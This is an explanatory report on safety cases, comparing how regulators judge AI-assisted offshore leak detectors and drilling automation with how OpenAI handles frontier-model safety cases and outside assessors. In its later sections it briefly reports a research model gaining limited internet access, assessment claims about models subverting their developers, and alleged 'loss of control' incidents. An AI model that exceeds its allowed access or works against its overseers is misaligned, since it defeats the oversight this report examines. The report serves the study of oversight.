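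| Fixed detectors miss | Undetected leaks with fixed detectors only | With both, independent failures | With both, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the company's figure) | One in 1,000 years | One in 10,000 years | One in 2,000 years |
| 48.5% (British records) | One in 21 years | One in 206 years | One in 100 years |

The value of the new detector depends heavily on which row is right. Suppose that 1 undetected leak in 100 ignites while a team is on board and kills two people, so each undetected leak causes 0.02 deaths on average. With shared failures, the new detector then prevents 0.00001 deaths a year in the first row and 0.00077 in the second. At £6 million per death prevented, the offshore figure from HSE's 2006 principles, the detector is worth £60 a year in the first row and about £4,600 in the second.

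The new detector could make people less safe. Pat-El, Mol and Drenth (2016) warn in *HSE Engineering of Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* that a single failed detector can leave a blind spot and force the company to send people out to repair it. Kråkenes, Evjemo and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Helicopter Safety Study 4* that helicopter accidents in the British sector killed 3.4 people per million person-flight hours between 1999 and 2019. At that rate, two extra repair trips a year would add 12 person-flight hours and about 0.00004 expected deaths. That is four times the benefit in the first row but about a twentieth of the benefit in the second.

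The company should also consider moving or adding fixed detectors before it buys the new detector. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) points out that an expensive measure may be reasonable on its own but not after a company has taken a simpler, cheaper one. If a better layout cut the fixed detectors' misses from 48.5 to 20 per cent, the new detector would have far fewer leaks left to find.

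### Trials with the right leaks

To answer defeater B, the company has to test the new detector on leaks that the fixed detectors miss. By the usual formula, if it detects all of 29 such leaks, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 in 10. The trial measures this rate directly, so the company no longer has to assume that the two systems fail independently. The company can also replace the top claim with one that doesn't depend on the disputed figure for the fixed detectors: "The new detector finds at least nine in ten of the sizeable leaks that the fixed detectors miss."

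If the detector caught all five of five such leaks, that would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 2, which corresponds to the twofold gain. Catching all 14 of 14 would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 5.

Waiting for real leaks would take too long. Even if the fixed detectors miss 48.5 per cent of leaks, this platform would take about 600 years to produce 29 suitable ones, and a fleet of 50 similar platforms would take 12 years. The company therefore has to stage releases with the fixed detectors switched on and count only those they miss. It would need about 60 releases to get roughly 29 misses if the detectors miss about half, but about 2,900 releases if they miss 1 in 100.

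The company could save time by choosing places where the fixed detectors are likely to fail. In the simulated module, for example, gas from some horizontal jets never rose to the lowest detectors, which were 3.9 metres above the deck. But it must not fill the trial with loud, high-pressure jets that the microphones detect easily. If a third of the leaks that escape the fixed detectors are at low pressure, about ten of the 29 in the trial should be too.

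The company could test the microphones with nitrogen, which doesn't burn, because they respond to any gas that escapes under pressure. But the camera can't detect nitrogen, which doesn't absorb infrared light. A trial of the whole system therefore needs a flammable gas such as methane, and the company may have to carry it out at a test site on land. It would then have to argue that the wind, noise and background there are similar enough to those on the platform.

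To have a good chance of passing, the new detector must be much better than the claim requires. If its true miss rate is 1 in 100, it has a 75 per cent chance of detecting all 29 leaks and a 92 per cent chance of passing a trial planned with 46 leaks and one permitted miss.

### Replacing the inspection visits

Suppose the trial succeeds, and the company now wants to cut the inspection visits from 12 a year to four because the new detector watches the platform all the time. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, expects more and more installations to have only a few maintenance visits a year, so many companies may want to make a similar change. The equipment would stay the same, but much of the argument would fail:

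| Part of the argument | Why it no longer holds | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | They include 12 visits a year | A revised safety case, which the regulator must accept if the change is material |
| Plant | Visitors also found rust, loose supports and tiny leaks before these became dangerous | Reports of past visits, sorted by whether the detector would have found each fault |
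| Component | The trial covered only leaks of at least 0.1 kg a second | Trials with much smaller leaks |
| Crew | If the control room dismissed a real alert, a team would arrive within a month. It may now take three | Trials with no help from visitors; a separate way to check an alert remotely |
| Change | The visitors tested the detector and cleaned its lens every month | A reliable remote test; proof that the lens stays clean enough for three months |

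Claim 2 holds because the new detector still cannot block an automatic shutdown. The claim about change is the easiest to overlook, because the evidence that the detector still works comes from the visits it appears to make unnecessary.

Past reports would show how much observation the company could lose. Suppose the visitors found 40 faults in five years, of which six were small leaks and 34 were problems such as rust, loose clamps and blocked drains. The new detector could not have found any of the 34. It might also have missed the six leaks, which visitors could find by checking individual joints with a hand-held ultrasonic detector. HSE strongly recommends these checks during normal maintenance because they work very well on small leaks.

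The company could then run both arrangements together for a year. Before each visit, the control room would write down every fault it expected the team to find, and the company would compare that list with the team's report.

The Norwegian company Aker BP is taking a similar step-by-step approach with an inspection robot on Fenris, a new platform with no permanent crew. Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026) reports that the trial is running before production starts in the third quarter of 2027. Aker BP's *Robot inspections at Fenris* says that the company will judge the robot on reliability, ease of use, effects on health, safety and the environment, and costs and benefits. Testing before production limits the danger if the robot fails, but the company would need a later trial to learn how well the robot notices gas leaks during production.

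### Weighing fewer flights against lost observation

Eight fewer trips would save 48 person-flight hours a year. At the British accident rate, that would prevent about 0.00016 deaths a year. Kråkenes and colleagues found a much lower rate in the Norwegian sector, 0.9 deaths per million person-flight hours, at which the saving would prevent about 0.00004 deaths a year. British accidents became much rarer after 2009, so the British rate probably overstates today's risk.

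Lost observation could cancel this benefit. With 0.02 deaths per undetected leak, one extra undetected leak in about 120 years would be enough at the British rate, and one in 460 years at the Norwegian rate. The next table shows how much the total number of leaks would have to rise to produce that result:

| Helicopter accident rate | Both systems miss 1 leak in 20 | Both systems miss 1 leak in 10 |
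|---|---|---|
| British, 1999–2019 | 163% | 82% |
| Norwegian, 1999–2019 | 43% | 22% |

If the company had still believed that both systems miss only 1 leak in 200, the same calculation would have let leaks become 17 times as frequent at the British rate.

Visiting teams found six small leaks in five years, or 1.2 a year. If 1 in 10 of these grew into a sizeable leak because the next team now arrives later, that would add 0.12 sizeable leaks a year to the existing 0.1. This rise of 120 per cent exceeds three of the four figures in the table. But visits can cause leaks, as maintenance on Piper Alpha showed, so the company should also check how many past leaks began during or soon after a visit.

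The company could still object that the visits cost too much. If each costs £10,000, dropping eight would save £80,000 a year. Even in the least favourable case in the table, the extra leaks would cause only about 0.0002 more deaths a year than the flights would have. At £6 million per death, preventing them is worth roughly £1,200 a year. On those figures alone, the cost of keeping the visits looks grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

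That calculation leaves out the other 34 faults, any of which might have led to a different kind of accident. It also resembles what Oil & Gas UK calls "reverse ALARP", in which a company argues that restoring an existing safety measure would cost too much for the benefit. Under the guidance, this argument is unacceptable because established good practice must still be met, or replaced by something equivalent, unless the original reason for the measure no longer applies. If regular inspection counts as good practice, the new detector is not equivalent to it. Preventing a leak is also preferable to detecting one under the guidance, even if both reduce risk equally.

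With these figures, the company should keep the 12 visits until it has something that finds the other faults. Its one argument for cutting them is that fewer visits would expose fewer people. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE has since withdrawn, allowed companies to relax controls in exceptional cases, for example when far fewer people were at risk. But Oil & Gas UK wants assessments to be cautious when the consequences could be severe, so that uncertainty doesn't lead a company to choose the less safe option.

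The company may also be able to avoid the flights without losing the observation. Pat-El and colleagues say that companies usually prefer to reach small unattended platforms by boat, and increasingly use ships with gangways that compensate for the movement of the sea. People can still fall or get trapped while crossing, and there are few data on how often these gangways fail. Under ALARP, the company should compare going by boat with flying before citing the danger of flying as a reason to stop inspecting.

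## Who judges the case

The company in the worked example believed its fixed gas detectors missed 1 leak in 100, although British records suggest such detectors miss nearly half. If its own staff overlooked that error, someone outside the company would have to catch it. In Britain and Australia, a regulator must accept the safety case before an installation can run. Norway's regulator supervises companies without accepting such a document. Developers of general-purpose AI models largely judge their own cases.

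### What a judge needs

Anyone judging a safety case for a leak camera has to understand both the plant and the model. A process engineer may see at once that a rack of pipes blocks the camera's view, yet accept 3,000 images of ten leaks as 3,000 separate tests. A machine-learning specialist may catch that error but could easily miss the blocked view.

A competent judge can do little without access to the evidence. The judge has to see the failed tests and discarded clips as well as the results the company chose to submit, and be able to question the people who did the work. If a supplier holds the training data, the judge also needs some right to examine it.

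A reviewer is independent if they can give an unwelcome answer without losing income, promotion or future access. But even an independent adviser who finds a dangerous gap can't make the company fix it. A regulator that can refuse the case can keep the camera out of service until the company has filled the gap. If that regulator lacks competence, however, it may accept a weak case or block a sound one.

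### Norway's letter on AI

In May 2025 Havtil wrote to oil companies, rig owners and onshore plants that its existing regulations apply to AI, because they set functional requirements for any technology. According to the letter, test criteria must cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation, and the maintenance programme must include checking models for biases and correcting them. A company that knows too little about the effects of a solution must choose a solution that reduces the uncertainty.

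The documentation rule helps most with access. A company that buys, modifies or builds an AI system must keep technical documentation and make it available to Havtil. The documentation may include the system's data and how its makers trained, tested and validated it. A company whose supplier keeps all of that secret could therefore have trouble satisfying the regulator.

### The orders to Equinor and Vår Energi

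Havtil had already spent three years trying to enforce one of these rules. In spring 2022 it audited automated drilling on Askepott, a rig at the Oseberg field. That June it ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, a drilling automation system that Equinor was then using on five facilities. According to Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025), meetings followed in 2023, and Havtil asked several times for the criteria to be clarified. Havtil then learned through other work that Equinor had installed Novos on several more rigs, or planned to.

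Equinor confirmed this in September 2025, saying that it still rated Novos at technology readiness level 4, "ready for first use", and that the qualification had not changed since 2022. Havtil called the wider use a serious breach and issued a second order on 19 December 2025. Equinor had to show through qualification by 1 June 2026 that Novos could meet the requirements, and could not use it on any more facilities until it had done so. The order did not require Equinor to stop using Novos where it was already running. Havtil gave Equinor three weeks to appeal to the Ministry of Energy and reminded it that the workers' representatives had to know of the decision. Havtil's notice does not record whether Equinor met the deadline.

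The order came three and a half years after the first one, and the system had spread in the meantime. A regulator that does not accept safety cases in advance has to discover such a change before it can object. British law might not have prevented this, because the dutyholder makes the first decision on whether a change is material.

Havtil (2026) audited Vår Energi's automated drilling over three days in December 2025 and found breaches in technology qualification, analyses and the handling of non-conformities. According to Havtil's full report, Vår Energi considered Novos and another system, Drilltronics, proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' own assessments and on good experience elsewhere, and decided that neither system needed qualification. Three months before the audit, Equinor had rated Novos no higher than ready for first use.

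Suppliers understand their products, but they have an interest in selling them and may know little about a particular well or crew. Good experience with a product elsewhere is weak evidence unless somebody recorded the failures and checked that the conditions were similar.

Vår Energi agreed that three other technologies needed qualification. It had no qualification process, so it used its ordinary management of change procedure. The company told Havtil that it followed a DNV recommended practice, but could not produce the kind of criteria that the practice describes. It also could not explain how it would qualify several systems working together, beyond commissioning and acceptance tests. On 5 February 2026 Havtil ordered the company to prepare criteria and complete the qualification before putting the systems into use, and to present a binding plan within two weeks.

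### Why the orders matter for learned components

Automated drilling systems can work without learned components, carrying out a sequence of drilling steps using only rules that engineers wrote. Neither order depends on whether any part of these systems learned from data. *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation for Havtil (Lootz, 2026), lists automated drilling among the industry's uses of AI, but that label does not establish how a particular system works.

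The orders still set a precedent because they rest on section 9 of Norway's Facilities Regulations, which covers any new technology or method and which Havtil's letter applies to AI. If a supplier's assurance and eight years of use by others are not enough for conventional software, they will hardly be enough for a trained model, whose response to new conditions is harder to predict. The orders show what Havtil is likely to demand, although they do not bind later decisions as a court ruling might, and another company could argue that its circumstances differ.

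It may have to demand this often. Lootz reports that companies are failing to qualify AI systems and products that contain AI, and that their plans for maintaining the models are somewhat unclear. She also describes a climate of great optimism and "FOMO" (fear of missing out).

### The Yggdrasil audits

Aker BP's Yggdrasil development raises the same questions on a larger scale. A control room on land will normally run the development's three new platforms. Two of them will have no permanent crew, and Aker BP wants to eventually leave the third empty for four weeks out of six.

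Havtil (2026) audited the project in late May 2026 and found four breaches. One concerned the automated sequences that the crew will use to start up the plant and operate the wells. Havtil counted about 1,800 of them in its full report. Aker BP had not assessed whether they were new technology or known technology used in a new way, and it explained most of its design criteria orally during the audit. Aker BP had tried out individual sequences in a simulator, which Havtil considered useful for finding errors early, but it had not tested what the crew would face when several ran at once. The sequences form about 1.6 million possible pairs. Many would never run together, but the company needs criteria for which combinations to test and which to forbid.

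By then Aker BP had built the control room. A 2025 workload analysis had warned that the work could be mentally demanding for the crew, which will eventually be two people. It assumed that digital tools still under development would work as intended. Havtil asked the company to report by 31 August how it would correct the breaches.

In November 2026 PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí* reported on a further audit, which dealt with AI directly. Havtil had found Aker BP in breach of the rules on technology qualification at Yggdrasil. It also found breaches in how the company identified and managed the risks of its planned robots, which will gradually take over routine inspections and look for gas leaks. Havtil had not yet published the details. In 2025 Aker BP had said that new technology was going through "an extensive qualification process", according to Aker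 Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can test a robot extensively without first deciding what result would be good enough.

PetroTimes adds that Havtil is now auditing several other companies. An earlier Havtil survey found that some companies keep a register of their AI systems and name the people responsible for them. Many others do not fully know what AI they are developing, buying or using, including the AI inside suppliers' products, and whoever judges their safety cases cannot examine components they have not listed.

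### Britain's approach

HSE takes much the same legal position. It considers that the main health and safety law, passed in 1974, covers AI like any other technology, because the law sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. A company whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also supervises the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery, so it can act against some suppliers as well as their customers.

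HSE wants to reach the point where AI risk "is no longer novel" and companies manage it like any other risk. The guidance it plans for 2026/27 would help offshore companies most if it settled questions such as whether retraining a leak camera is a material change. HSE will also need assessors who can judge a company's answer, and it says it is still building its AI expertise.

One way to build expertise is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and developers work through a possible use of new technology before anyone has to approve it. HSE worked with the nuclear regulator (ONR) and the Environment Agency on sandboxing for AI in nuclear installations. In a sandbox, regulators can see evidence early and developers can learn which objections to expect. But regulators must still decide separately whether a particular plant may use the technology, and those who helped to shape a proposal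 may find it harder to reject later.

### Outside review of a driverless taxi

A regulator can have the power to refuse permission and still depend on the company for evidence. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's permits, said that the company first showed it a video ending before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

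The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It could act quickly because it already controlled the permits, but it said it had learned what happened only through another agency. An offshore regulator could have the same problem with a leak camera if the company chose which footage to hand over after a missed leak. Requiring the company to preserve all the original footage and give the regulator direct access to it would make this less likely.

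### Developers of general-purpose AI

Some developers of general-purpose models have also adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

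OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes precautions for research, internal use and public release. The safety-case process requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. It also disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access.

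The halt is evidence that a developer can sometimes refuse itself permission, even at a commercial cost. But OpenAI also decided when training was safe to resume. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026.

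In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at York argued that developers were borrowing the reputation of safety cases without the methods that had earned it. They objected to cases that begin only at release. A developer that started earlier might change how it trains a model to keep it from learning how to make weapons, and use that decision as part of the safety argument. The researchers also criticised plans to write a separate case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They warned of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has already done.

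Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who fears that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

OpenAI's plan to write safety cases during training partly addresses the York criticism about timing, but it does not settle who outside the company has to be convinced.

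### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

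Apollo will send six people for four months. The terms quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, list four claims for them to assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model planned it, its reasoning would be detectable.

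Each of these is specific enough for an assessor to look for a defeater. The assessors may also see more of the system than an offshore inspector usually would, including training data, source code and saved versions of the models. Havtil's audit of Vår Energi consisted of three interviews, company presentations and a review of documents.

Their access still has limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments,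 that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Regulators also keep some information confidential. Havtil, for example, withheld part of its Yggdrasil report.

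A larger difference appears if the assessors reach a bad conclusion. Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI could not detect a model's plan to subvert its safeguards. Apollo can publish that finding, but the terms give it no power to stop the training run. An offshore regulator can refuse a case or order a company to act. The next table compares these arrangements, including the independent verifier that a British dutyholder must engage:

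| Judge | Competence | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore regulator | Specialists in many offshore fields; HSE is still building AI expertise | The submitted case and inspections | Public body | Can refuse the case before operation begins |
| Havtil | Knows the industry and audits automation and AI directly | Can require documentation of training and testing | Public body | Accepts no safety case, but can order a company to act |
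| Offshore verifier | Must understand the safety-critical elements it checks | Designs, certificates and tests | May not check its own work, but the dutyholder engages it | Can record reservations only |
| OpenAI's leadership | Has the company's own model developers to draw on | Everything the company has | None | Can stop training or release |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Specialists in testing and analysing models | Broad but selective, on agreed terms | Separate organisations working under agreements with OpenAI | None |

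### Whether existing law is enough

Torleif Husebø, a senior official at Havtil, says in its *AI requires a holistic perspective* that the petroleum regulations "hold up well" for AI, although technical standards need more work. The orders to Equinor and Vår Energi support that view, since Havtil issued them without an AI-specific law. General rules also go out of date more slowly. A detailed rule written for image classifiers might not fit an AI agent that drafts maintenance plans.

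The same audits provide the best argument for more specific rules. A functional requirement works only if companies recognise that it applies to them. Vår Energi thought that proven systems needed no qualification, and Aker BP had not considered whether its sequences needed any. Havtil says in its letter that the industry has repeatedly asked for guidance. A specific rule could state when a retrained model needs fresh approval, or require each company to keep a register of its learned components.

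The European Union's AI Act is more specific. According to AIOTI (2025), an industry body, the act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws. Such rules can apply directly to suppliers, which would help a dutyholder that cannot obtain evidence about a model's training. But the dutyholder would still need a safety case for its own platform.

Offshore regulators already have the power to act, so clearer guidance and more expert assessors would probably help more than a separate AI law. If regulators still find companies overlooking learned components after the guidance appears, the argument for a compulsory register will be much stronger.

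Developers of general-purpose models are in a different position, because none of the arrangements OpenAI describes requires an outside body to accept its safety case. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can punish past failures and may change later behaviour, but it does not ensure that anyone independent assesses the safety evidence before a failure occurs.

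OpenAI wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory, and supports California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. In a later proposal, its leaders said developers should prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce this and what role governments would play.

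The proposal would base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator relying on these figures would know only what the developer reported, so any law giving it the power to refuse would also have to let it run the measurements itself.
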